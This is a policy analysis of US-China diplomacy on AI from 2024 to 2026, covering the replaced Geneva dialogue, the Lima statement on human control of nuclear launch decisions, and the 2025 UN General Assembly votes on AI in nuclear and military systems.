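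Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to a news aggregator's summary (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Trump said that they had talked about superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but had not discussed a specific definition. The next day Bessent, back from Shenzhen, said that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

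There is no public record of a separate session of the dialogue that month. Neither government announced a date or a delegation, or published a readout. On 24 November, five days after the summit, a picture caption in Caixin still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. Officials could have met without announcing it, but that would have been a change of habit for the Chinese side, which had reported the New York exchange within a day even though it had only one sentence to say about it.

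Whether the governments kept their promise depends on what they meant by an "exchange". If a conversation between the presidents was enough, as Yonhap expected, then Trump and Xi held the exchange on 19 November, when Bessent was also in Shenzhen. Its known results would be the phrase "minimum guardrails" and the military agreement.

That reading is generous, because Bessent had promised an exchange on testing methods and the Chinese negotiator had said that November was for specific problems, and presidents do not usually work through such things themselves. A working session would probably have led to at least a named contact point for the incident channel, or a sentence about which incidents it covers, but neither government had published anything of the kind by early December. The safest conclusion is that the November exchange took place only as part of the summit, if it took place at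 all.

The lack of a working session is a warning sign, but a weaker one than the silence after Geneva, because the two presidents had met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time.

### A worked example: a stolen model attacks banks

To see what each arrangement could do, suppose that a criminal group steals a copy of an advanced American AI model. The group uses it to break into banks, and within hours the attacks disrupt payment systems in the United States and China. Chinese investigators can tell that the attacks come from an American model but not who is running it, and some suspect the US government.

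Under the Geneva dialogue, American officials would have had no special channel for explaining the attack. The dialogue was a meeting, with no duty officer, phone number or agreed form of message for use between sessions. The officials could have telephoned the Chinese embassy, used some other ordinary channel, or raised the attack at the next round, which never took place. At best, an earlier session might have helped the two sides get to know each other and agree on what such an attack would look like, but the delegations in Geneva did not get that far.

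With a working incident channel, the American government could immediately tell Chinese officials that criminals had stolen the model, that no US agency was directing the attacks and that certain kinds of banking software were at risk. Chinese officials could then protect systems that the model had not yet reached, and they would have an explanation to weigh before deciding whether to retaliate. This is presumably what Bessent had in mind when he said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

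The example also raises every question that the two governments have left open. A warning would first be useful when the company discovers the theft, before any bank has lost money, but a theft alone may not count as a serious incident. Somebody in Washington has to decide, and it is unclear whether that person works at the Treasury, the White House or an intelligence agency. The message also has to reach a Chinese official who understands it and has the authority to act at any hour.

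A detailed warning helps the other side defend itself, but it also reveals to a rival what the model can do and perhaps how the thieves got it. American officials might therefore send a warning too vague to be useful. Chinese officials would also have to decide whether to believe it, because a government that had launched the attack itself would have good reason to blame criminals. A channel can't remove that suspicion, but it can give the two sides a quick way to exchange evidence if they are willing to.

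The 2026 dialogue would matter mainly before and after an attack. Beforehand, officials could agree on definitions, what a warning should contain and who answers it. Afterwards, they could review what went wrong. Yuyuan Tantian similarly argues that without notifications there is no record of past cases, and without one nobody can see how the risks are changing.

The channel would be easiest to use when criminals were behind an attack. If one of the two governments had ordered it, that government would be very unlikely to use the channel to admit it. An accident falls between these cases. A government that had lost control of its own AI system might want to warn the other side quickly, but doing so would mean admitting an embarrassing failure and perhaps revealing a secret programme.

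### Why this replaced the Geneva dialogue

The 2026 dialogue has the same basic purpose as the Geneva one, to let the two governments discuss the risks of AI, but it differs in almost every other way.

| | Geneva dialogue, 2024 | 2026 AI dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese lead | Head of a foreign ministry department | Vice-premier in charge of the trade talks |
| US lead | Officials from the State Department and the National Security Council | Treasury secretary |
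| Setting | A separate meeting on AI | A round of trade talks |
| Agreed subject | None; each side described its own | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Emergency contact | None announced | Incident channel, agreed but not yet explained |

Analysts in China tend to describe the 2026 talks as a continuation. Fudan University calls them a "resumption" of a mechanism that the two countries had formally established in Geneva and that had then stalled. Some official Chinese statements also suggest continuity. On 28 September, Guo said that China was willing to "maintain exchanges" with the United States through the inter-governmental dialogue on AI, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In the Japanese version, Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), China is ready to "continue" communicating through it. Beijing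 also used the term "inter-governmental dialogue" for the Geneva talks.

This is weak evidence. Guo did not mention 2024, and "maintain" could refer to exchanges that began eight days earlier in New York. The phrase is also a stock expression in Chinese diplomacy. Translation adds to the uncertainty. In Sputnik's Chinese text, Bessent announces a "new round" of dialogue, which suggests a series already under way, while in the English reports he announces a "new" dialogue.

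The evidence for a fresh start is stronger. In May, Guo said the presidents had agreed to "launch" a dialogue, and in September both governments used the word "establish", which governments do not normally use for something they think they already have. A commentary in the Chinese state press, Qianlong's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), calls the arrangement a brand-new regular platform. Neither Xinhua's bulletin nor the passage on AI that Yonhap quotes from the White House fact sheet refers to Geneva, Woodside or anything else Biden and Xi had agreed.

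The change of lead agency supports the same conclusion and has practical effects. Fudan University notes that the trade teams meet fairly often, which gives AI a steadier channel than it had before. Officials can now discuss AI whenever the trade negotiators meet, without a separate political decision each time. But AI has to compete for time with tariffs, minerals and farm goods, and a quarrel over any of those could also stop the AI talks.

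Having the same officials handle AI and trade also ties the AI talks more closely to export controls, which US officials had refused to negotiate over in Geneva. Fudan University expects the dialogue to lean towards such issues and calls chips the most practical test of each side's sincerity. There is little sign of a bargain so far. Around the time of the May summit, Reuters reported that Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, but Greer said that chip controls had not been a major topic at the summit. In November, just before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips, according to BigGo Finance.

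Beijing may have given up more than Washington to get the new dialogue. At the press conference on 28 September, a foreign reporter suggested to Guo that the arrangement looked more like the American approach, which is limited to safety and warnings, than the broad international rules China had been promoting. In Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), Guo did not answer that directly but repeated China's usual position that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Beijing therefore seems to have added a bilateral dialogue to its policy without changing the rest.

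The Geneva dialogue therefore lapsed and was then replaced. The new dialogue is led by more senior officials, has an agreed purpose, and comes with an incident channel, which Biden's AI understandings with China lacked. But it has produced less discussion. The Geneva delegations met solely to discuss AI, while the only confirmed exchange between officials under the new arrangement was one item in a round of trade talks.

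## The Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons

The Geneva dialogue lapsed because nobody arranged a second meeting. The statement on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima on 16 November 2024 required no meetings, so it is harder to tell whether it still holds. Chinese officials still cited it in 2026. No senior Trump administration official is known to have publicly cited or rejected it, although the administration has kept a broader American rule on human involvement in nuclear decisions.

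### What each side published

According to the White House readout, the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to "consider carefully the potential risks" and to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner".

The Chinese foreign ministry's main readout and the Chinese-language report that Han and Yang wrote for Xinhua both omitted the second sentence. A ministry spokesperson then included it in a separate overview, which the ministry posted about three and a half hours after the readout.

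| Text | On nuclear weapons | On military AI |
|---|---|---|
| White House readout | Leaders "affirmed" the need for human control over the decision | "Prudent and responsible manner" |
| Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs readout, in English | Same wording, but leaders "stressed" the need | Nothing |
| Han and Yang, in Chinese | 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定 (humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons) | Nothing |
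| Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs overview, in English | Leaders "affirmed" the need | "Prudent and responsible attitude" |

The omission probably means little. The main Chinese readout also omits the American phrases about addressing AI risks and improving safety, as did China's Woodside readout, and the spokesperson restored those phrases too. Beijing is unlikely to have published the sentence on military AI by lunchtime if it had objected to it.

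The Chinese wording is slightly ambiguous. Grammatically, it could also mean that the two countries should keep to a decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons. That would be a broader promise, because "use" covers more than the decision to use them. The English versions support the narrower reading, and neither government seems to have treated the difference as important.

None of these four texts mentions AI in the words about nuclear weapons, so the link to AI comes from the surrounding text. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a two-sentence item on the Chinese government's website, makes the link explicit by adding "instead of AI". Read literally, the wording in the readouts would also rule out a launch system that ran on simple automatic triggers without AI.

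### How Beijing came to say it

The idea had circulated in Washington for almost four years. In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory panel, recommended that the main nuclear powers declare that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It also wanted Washington to discuss with Russia and China how AI affects crises, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026).

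The United States, Britain and France made the pledge first. In August 2022 they submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty that recognises five nuclear-armed states and commits its other members not to acquire the weapons. In the paper, they promised to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In its defence AI strategy that June, Britain had already urged other nuclear states to make similar commitments.

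In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar statement. But the United States and China no longer had regular talks on nuclear weapons, the obvious forum for a promise about AI. They had discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, the month of the Woodside summit, but China chose not to continue the talks. Its stated reason was American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

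The United States had also weakened its own campaign. The first version of the political declaration on military AI that it launched in 2023 included the nuclear commitment. Kimball (2026) points out in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the published text no longer does. Daryl Kimball runs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons.

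Nearly 100 countries, including China, took part in a September 2024 summit in Seoul on the responsible military use of AI, according to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). About 60 of them adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that called for human control over nuclear use, but China did not. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* noted that the White House had already disclosed an earlier Chinese refusal to make a commitment in this area.

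Two months later, Xi affirmed the principle in Lima. According to the White House transcript, when a reporter asked Sullivan what had changed, he said only that the two countries now had an agreement they had not had at Woodside, and that Beijing would have to explain its own thinking. Beijing has not done so publicly.

The wording may help explain why China accepted the Lima sentence but not the Seoul blueprint. The blueprint repeated the 2022 formula of the three Western powers almost word for word, including the part about "informing and executing", while the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. China was improving its early-warning and command systems at the time, so it may have been unwilling to promise anything about how software would inform its leaders. It may also have preferred a sentence agreed between two presidents to a text that the United States and its allies had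 written first. Both explanations are guesses, but the narrower wording looks like one of the concessions needed to reach agreement.

### What the sentence covers

Biden and Xi affirmed a need to "maintain" human control. The verb implies that both countries already had it, so neither had to change anything. They also did not promise each other to keep it, since affirming a need is weaker than making a commitment.

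They also left "human control" undefined. Since 2012 the US Defense Department has distinguished between a human "in the loop", who must select the target and authorise the attack, and a human "on the loop", who can only step in to stop an automatic one. If a system would launch missiles unless an officer cancelled within two minutes, the officer would be on the loop, and a government could argue that this amounts to human control. American policy would not allow such a system, because it requires a human in the loop.

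A standing order raises a similar problem. A leader could order in advance that missiles be launched if the capital is destroyed and a computer confirms it. The leader would have made a decision, but perhaps years earlier and about a different situation. Most people would say this breaks the spirit of the Lima statement, but its text doesn't settle the matter. Specialists still debate what "meaningful human control" means, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026).

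The largest gap in the Lima sentence is that it does not cover the steps before and after the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the decision, AI can flag a launch and suggest targets for a response. Afterward, software can check that an order is genuine, choose its route through damaged networks and pass it to the launch crews. Other texts cover some of these tasks.

| Text | Informing the leader | Deciding | Carrying out the order |
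|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Human control and involvement | A "sovereign" decision | Human control and involvement |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Not covered | Human control | Not covered |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Not covered | The president decides | "Positive human actions" |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Human in the loop | The president decides | Human in the loop |

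The broader texts do not bar AI from early warning either. They require a person to take part, but that person may still rely on software.

Nobody can verify the Lima statement. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but they can't see who or what makes a launch decision. An inspector would need access to some of the most secret computer systems in either country, and engineers could change the software the day after the visit.

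The two presidents did not schedule any follow-up. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) noted that it was unclear at the time whether the statement would lead to further talks. The Arms Control Association found that by July 2026 the major nuclear powers had not agreed on definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations and were not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice.

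### A false alarm

Suppose China tests a submarine-launched missile and gives the United States little notice, as it reportedly did on 6 July 2026. An American early-warning system that uses AI to combine satellite and radar data wrongly classifies the test as the start of an attack and reports several more missiles that do not exist.

Suppose an officer sees a warning of a missile attack that software rates as almost certain. Commanders brief the president, who has a few minutes before the missiles would reach American silos. Planning software has already produced a list of responses, with targets for each. The president chooses one and gives the order, and the crews carry it out.

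The United States has honoured the Lima statement throughout. After hearing from other humans, a human decided to use nuclear weapons and started a nuclear war over a test.

The stricter American rule might not have helped, because the officer and the commanders were all in the loop but had no time to find out whether the software was wrong. Kimball calls part of this danger "automation bias", the tendency of people under stress to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement. He also quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, on the risk that AI gives leaders false confidence in their understanding of events.

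Kimball proposes several remedies. One is to keep AI early-warning software physically disconnected from the authority to launch. That would stop a machine from starting a war by itself, but it would not help in this example, because the president acts on the false report. Kimball's proposal to ban AI from selecting targets would at least slow down the choice of a response. The most far-reaching remedy is to stop planning for prompt retaliation, so that a president can wait to see whether the reported missiles are real before deciding whether to fire.

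Advance notice of missile tests would also help, since the operators would know that a launch was a test. In 2026 the United States proposed a system of launch notices and a crisis communication link among the five recognised nuclear powers. Neither proposal had won consensus by May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

The same accident could happen in Beijing. China's nuclear forces may be moving towards an "early warning counter strike strategy", under which China would fire after detecting an attack but before the missiles arrived, according to SIPRI yearbook findings reported in the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026). China has long pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, but that pledge would not prevent this accident, because a leader who launched in response to a false alarm would break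 it unknowingly.

### What each country's own rules require

The American rules predate the Lima statement and do not depend on it. Biden's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. In October 2024 the administration added an explicit prohibition to its national security policy on AI, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* noted after the Lima meeting. The framework issued with that month's national security memorandum barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from those actions. A later president can withdraw or rewrite such a document without Congress.

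Congress added its own version that December, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Under that section, it is US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. "Should not" is weaker than a ban, and the principle covers carrying out an order but not the information the order is based on. Still, a statute is harder to undo than a presidential memorandum, because repealing it takes another act of Congress.

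The defence act for fiscal year 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Many are meant to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI, others require it to write policy, and one creates a committee of senior officials to deal with advanced AI. These provisions could eventually affect nuclear systems, but the 2025 act still addresses more directly who must act when a president gives a nuclear order. The 2027 act was unfinished when the Congressional Research Service updated its survey on 19 November 2026.

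The Trump administration restated the rule itself in May 2026, in its national report for the NPT review conference. The Arms Control Association reports that the administration promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. This commitment is almost the same as the one in Biden's 2022 policy, and it is the best evidence of current policy, whatever happened to the October 2024 memorandum. The details may change again, because the Pentagon was planning to revise its guidance on nuclear use that August, with more emphasis on tactical weapons, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

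US nuclear forces still use AI. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which operates those forces, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data. This fits the rule as long as a person remains involved, but it makes the quality of that involvement more important than simply whether a person is involved.

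China has published much less. Its arms-control white paper of November 2025 calls for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" for weapons that use AI and for all relevant systems to stay under human control, but the quoted passage doesn't single out nuclear weapons. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) gives more detail. It describes the command of China's nuclear forces as highly centralised and under the strict orders of the Central Military Commission, the body that runs the armed forces. It also lists early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities that China is improving.

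Central command makes a fully automatic launch unlikely, since leaders who want every order to come from the top have little reason to let a machine issue one, but it is not a rule about AI. The Arms Control Association lists only two Chinese commitments on human control, and only the Lima statement is specifically about nuclear weapons. Without it, the United States would still have several stronger rules on paper, but China would lose its clearest public pledge on the subject.

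### What happened to it after January 2025

China reaffirmed the statement in writing. The foreign ministry published its NPT report on 21 April 2026, its first such report since 2021, according to Wang in the *South China Morning Post*. In one paragraph, the ministry recalls that the Chinese and American heads of state affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The paragraph also includes the sentence on developing military AI prudently, which the ministry had left out of its first readout in 2024.

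That paragraph appears in the part of the report on transparency and confidence-building, right after a list of promises by the nuclear powers not to aim their weapons at one another. Beijing therefore presents the Lima statement as part of a standing record of nuclear restraint, even though Biden, who agreed to it, had left office 15 months earlier.

Chinese officials did not press the point at the conference itself. In its statement on nuclear disarmament on 1 May, the Chinese delegation (2026) mentioned neither AI nor Lima, though it did ask the five recognised nuclear powers to keep carrying out their 2022 joint statement on preventing nuclear war. Much of the rest criticised an unnamed "nuclear superpower", plainly the United States, and mentioning a joint achievement with Washington would have seemed out of place.

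The American record is thinner. The national report shows that the Trump administration supports the principle, but the commitment the Arms Control Association quotes from it concerns only American policy. The presidents had a good opportunity to repeat the joint statement at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Just before the summit, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that they reaffirm it and perhaps go further. Trump said afterwards that he had discussed "denuclearization" with Xi, but neither side reported a renewed promise on human control.

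Two resolutions in Congress call for talks with Russia and China on reducing nuclear risk, and the Senate Armed Services Committee wants Pentagon officials to brief it on existing and possible measures involving all three countries. The Congressional Research Service still cited the Lima statement in November 2026, but said it was unclear whether either country had taken any steps in line with it.

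In late 2025, the United Nations General Assembly voted on AI in nuclear command systems, a related test for both governments.

The sentence on military AI has fared worse in practice. In 2026 both countries declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, though Chinese officials at the summit still called for prudence. Kimball describes the Trump administration as trying to speed up the adoption of AI and autonomous weapons, while diplomacy on limits has stalled. This does not clearly contradict the Lima wording, which requires so little that a government can move quickly and still call itself prudent.

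Beijing therefore still treated the nuclear sentence as a joint commitment, while Washington kept only its content, as national policy. Because their own rules already required more, Trump's officials had no need to disown the sentence and little use for it unless they wanted to build on it with China.

### Whether it was worth having

The sceptical view is that Biden and Xi ruled out something neither was planning to do, and did not restrict the uses of AI that their militaries wanted. The United States had made a broader promise two years earlier, Sullivan himself did not think the danger was imminent, and China's leaders had their own reasons for keeping tight control of nuclear weapons.

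Chatham House, by contrast, argues that the statement reduced concern that major powers might automate the decision to launch. Perhaps more important, in its view, the two countries showed they could agree on the subject at all. China's refusal in Seoul supports this. If the statement had required no concession at all, Beijing could have made it in September 2024, or in 2022. Getting Xi to make it took more than a year of negotiation, at a time when China would not continue ordinary nuclear talks.

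China's refusal of the Seoul text does not prove that the Lima text was a real concession, however, because the two made different promises. The Western formula might have restricted how China used AI in early warning, which the Lima text did not do. Biden probably secured China's agreement to a joint statement by giving up the part of the Western formula that would have mattered most in a false alarm.

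Sullivan's standard was whether the two countries could start with a basic principle and "build from there". By late 2026 they had not held talks on what human control means or exchanged any known information on how they apply it. Their new dialogue on AI had not publicly taken up nuclear command, and the nuclear dialogue that Trump and Xi promised with Vladimir Putin on 19 November 2026 had produced no steps. The Lima statement can still be useful two years later, especially since one side keeps citing it. As a modest second step, each government could tell the other which parts of its warning system use AI and who has the authority to dismiss its warnings.

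## The 2025 UN votes on AI in nuclear and military systems

No senior Trump administration official is known to have rejected the Lima statement. But in autumn 2025 the United States voted against a UN General Assembly resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems and quoted the statement in its preamble. China abstained. The United States also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, which China supported.

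Both drafts started in the First Committee, where all UN members debate disarmament and security. The committee votes on each draft, and the General Assembly then votes on it, usually with a similar result. Even a resolution that "demands" something is not binding, so the votes matter here mainly as evidence of each government's position.

### What resolution 80/23 asks for

Mexico led the nuclear resolution, at first with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Ten more states later co-sponsored it, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). None of the sixteen has nuclear weapons. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) notes that the resolution was the Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command, control and communications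 (NC3).

The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs, the numbered ones in which the Assembly acts:

1. The Assembly demands that humans keep "control and oversight" of NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies and doctrines to that effect, if they have not already done so. The policies should rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks these states to tell other countries voluntarily how they apply the policies, as far as national security allows.
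3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states would work out in disarmament bodies and treaty meetings.
4. It puts the subject on the provisional agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session.

The preamble expresses concern that AI could shorten the time leaders have to respond, and that its errors could lead to the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. One paragraph takes note of what China and the United States affirmed on 16 November 2024, and urges other states to make similar declarations. In UN usage, "taking note" implies neither approval nor disapproval. The next paragraph takes note of the French and British policy of keeping humans involved in informing and carrying out nuclear decisions, but does not mention the United States, which made that pledge jointly with them in 2022.

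Mexico revised the draft to win more support. Egypt voted for it but regretted that it had lost much of its ambition on disarmament, and complained that the nuclear-weapon states had still "elected to turn their back", according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland also voted in favour and thought the revisions had made the text more focused and balanced.

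### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The First Committee approved the nuclear draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, on 31 October 2025, the day after Trump and Xi met in Busan. (This date comes from the UN General Assembly's list; Klare gives 6 November.) The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine states that voted against it: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All except the Central African Republic had also voted no in committee.

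China abstained in the committee vote, according to the official list. The UN's account of the December vote names only the states that voted against the resolution, and China is not among them. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained again.

The committee's votes on the two resolutions show how differently the nuclear-armed states treated them.

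| State | AI in nuclear command (80/23) | AI in the military domain (80/58) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against |
| Israel | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Against | Against |
| Britain | Against | For |
| France | Against | For |
| China | Abstained | For |
| India | Abstained | For |
| Pakistan | Abstained | For |

Withholding support for the nuclear text evidently did not mean that a government wanted machines to launch nuclear weapons. All 29 NATO members other than the United States, Britain and France abstained in committee, as did Japan and South Korea. Australia, another close American ally, voted in favour. Japan said it considered the subject important and valued Mexico's work, but saw a need to balance the risks of AI against its opportunities.

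The committee also voted separately on two paragraphs of the nuclear text. One, in the preamble, lists technical weaknesses of AI, such as malfunctions and hallucinations. The other puts the subject on the 2026 agenda. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against both, and China abstained.

### The American switch on military AI

Resolution 80/58 covers military AI generally. The Assembly encourages states to address the technology's opportunities and challenges, but does not ban any weapon or use of AI. It also arranges informal exchanges in Geneva, where states can discuss a report by the UN Secretary-General and possible next steps. Klare describes a three-day meeting in 2026, after which the UN's disarmament office was to write a summary for the next Assembly session.

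The Netherlands and South Korea spoke for the draft in committee, which approved it by 163 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 167 votes to 5, again with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, while Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

In committee, China voted for the draft as a whole and for each of the fourteen paragraphs put to a separate vote. The United States opposed eight of those paragraphs, abstained on five and supported one. On three of the eight, it was the only state to vote no.

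The Assembly adopted the first resolution on this subject, 79/239, on 24 December 2024, four weeks before Trump took office. Klare notes that the United States voted for it. The United States had changed sides by the 2025 vote, but Klare reports no comparable switch by China.

The change of administration best explains why the American vote changed. American diplomats cited the Trump administration's policy when they explained the vote. The United States could instead have been reacting to the text, since by 2025 the Assembly was arranging meetings and discussing next steps, but Britain and France, which have similar military interests, voted for the 2025 version.

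Mexico's nuclear resolution does not allow the same comparison, because it had no predecessor for Biden's diplomats to vote on. In 2025 the United States voted no, as did Britain and France. The three governments often act together on nuclear texts. In the same session they all asked for votes on drafts about the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons and about reducing nuclear danger, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. A Democratic administration might well have joined Britain and France in voting against Mexico's resolution.

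### The reasons the Americans gave

The United States said in its *Explanation of vote* on military AI that the administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It warned that the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" with "centralized control" over a critical technology and American "warfighters". It added that trying to decide the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. Kratsios had used very similar language at the Security Council in September.

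The delegation did not argue against responsible use of military AI. It called the United States the "gold standard" and said the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, was the first military to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI. It also welcomed engagement with other countries "outside the UN", which leaves room for bilateral understandings such as the Lima statement.

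The resolution on military AI leads to three days of informal talks and contains no enforcement powers, which is far short of a regime. The American objection makes more sense as a worry about precedent, since the delegation said the resolution "risks starting down" a path. Informal talks at the UN sometimes grow into negotiations, but the United States could have joined these talks and still opposed any later attempt to write binding rules.

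The Americans used the phrase "global governance regime" about military AI, not about Mexico's nuclear text. Klare describes the second no vote as consistent with the same outlook, which is a reasonable inference but goes further than what the Americans said in their speech.

The United States separately explained its votes on nuclear weapons on 3 November. The speech covered nuclear tests, radioactive waste and the cost of a proposed expert group, but not AI. For other texts, the American delegate referred to a joint explanation that France had delivered for itself, Britain and the United States the previous Friday, the day of the vote. Reaching Critical Will lists the three countries' joint explanation on the AI text and an explanation by China. The UN's summary of the December session doesn't give any state's reasons for its vote on the nuclear resolution, so most of the clues to motive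 have to come from the voting pattern.

In the 3 November speech, the US delegate also accused China of the largest nuclear build-up since the end of the Cold War and urged other countries to press Beijing to engage in arms control. The delegate did not mention the Lima statement, a recent but modest example of such engagement.

### Did the vote disown the Lima statement?

There is a serious case that it did. The resolution's main point, set out in its first operative paragraph, is the demand for human control. The United States could have abstained, as China and nearly all of NATO did, but it voted against a text that quoted its own joint affirmation and urged other governments to follow that example. It was also one of the four states that asked for recorded votes, along with Britain, France and Russia.

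That argument treats the Lima statement and the resolution as if they were about the same thing. They overlap in only one place.

| | Lima statement | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | The presidents "affirmed the need" | The Assembly "demands" |
| What humans must control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Entire NC3 systems |
| Meaning of control | No definition | Adds "oversight", but no definition |
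| Decisions by machines | Implicit rejection | Explicit rejection, for states to adopt as national policy |
| Publication | No request | Nuclear-weapon states should publish policies and doctrines |
| Follow-up | None | Voluntary reporting, more talks and a place on the 2026 agenda |
| Disarmament | No mention | Elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee |

The overlap is the second paragraph's clause on systems that would start nuclear decisions by themselves. A government could accept that clause and still vote no because it disliked almost everything else in the table.

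The wider scope matters in practice. For example, an American communications network might use AI to reroute messages to a submarine when a relay station fails, without an officer approving each route. The Lima statement would allow this, because the president still decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The first paragraph of the UN resolution covers the network itself, so the government would have to show that people oversee it, though the text does not specify how closely. Switzerland made a related criticism, that the resolution did not address the particular problems of ensuring human control in the nuclear field.

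The British and French votes are the best reason to doubt that a no vote meant rejecting human control. Both countries voted against the resolution even though its preamble notes their own policy on human control, immediately after the Lima statement. The wording of that policy is also closer to the UN demand than the narrower Lima sentence is. Reading the American vote as disowning Lima would imply that Britain and France disowned a policy they both describe as long-standing. All three much more likely had other objections.

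Their vote against the agenda paragraph suggests a reason for their opposition. That paragraph contains no rule about AI or nuclear weapons and only provides for the Assembly to discuss the subject again. Opposing it makes sense for a government that does not want the UN to keep working on its nuclear command systems, whatever it thinks of human control. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, similarly concludes that the major nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution to avoid future commitments that might constrain them. ORF infers this from the votes rather than from government statements, but the vote on the agenda paragraph is consistent with that conclusion.

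None of the four states that asked for votes obtained a separate vote on the demand for human control or on the paragraph about Lima, so the United States never had to vote on either by itself. Its diplomats may not have objected to those paragraphs, or they may have wanted to avoid a record of opposing them. Either way, the administration did not use the occasion to repudiate the Lima statement directly.

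The United States also voted against many other texts that autumn. In committee, it was the only state to oppose a text on the work of the UN Disarmament Commission, which passed by 168 votes to 1. It alone also opposed a text on confidence-building in Central Africa. The American delegate said on 3 November that the votes partly reflected a wish to make the UN more efficient. Because the United States voted no so often, a no vote on AI is weaker evidence of its views on AI.

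Later American policy supports the same conclusion. In its May 2026 treaty report, five months after the Assembly vote, the administration promised to keep a human in the loop, a stricter commitment than the Lima sentence.

The vote showed that the administration would not help turn the Lima statement into an international standard, even when other countries cited it as a model. The vote was not a repudiation of the statement, but it was a loss, because the statement had no follow-up of its own and Mexico's resolution offered one of the few ways to build on it.

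### Why China abstained

The content made the choice harder for China than for the United States. The United States could have claimed that the rule it had already published met most of the second paragraph. But China had published no nuclear doctrine explaining how people would control AI in its command systems, and a yes vote would have made that omission more awkward.

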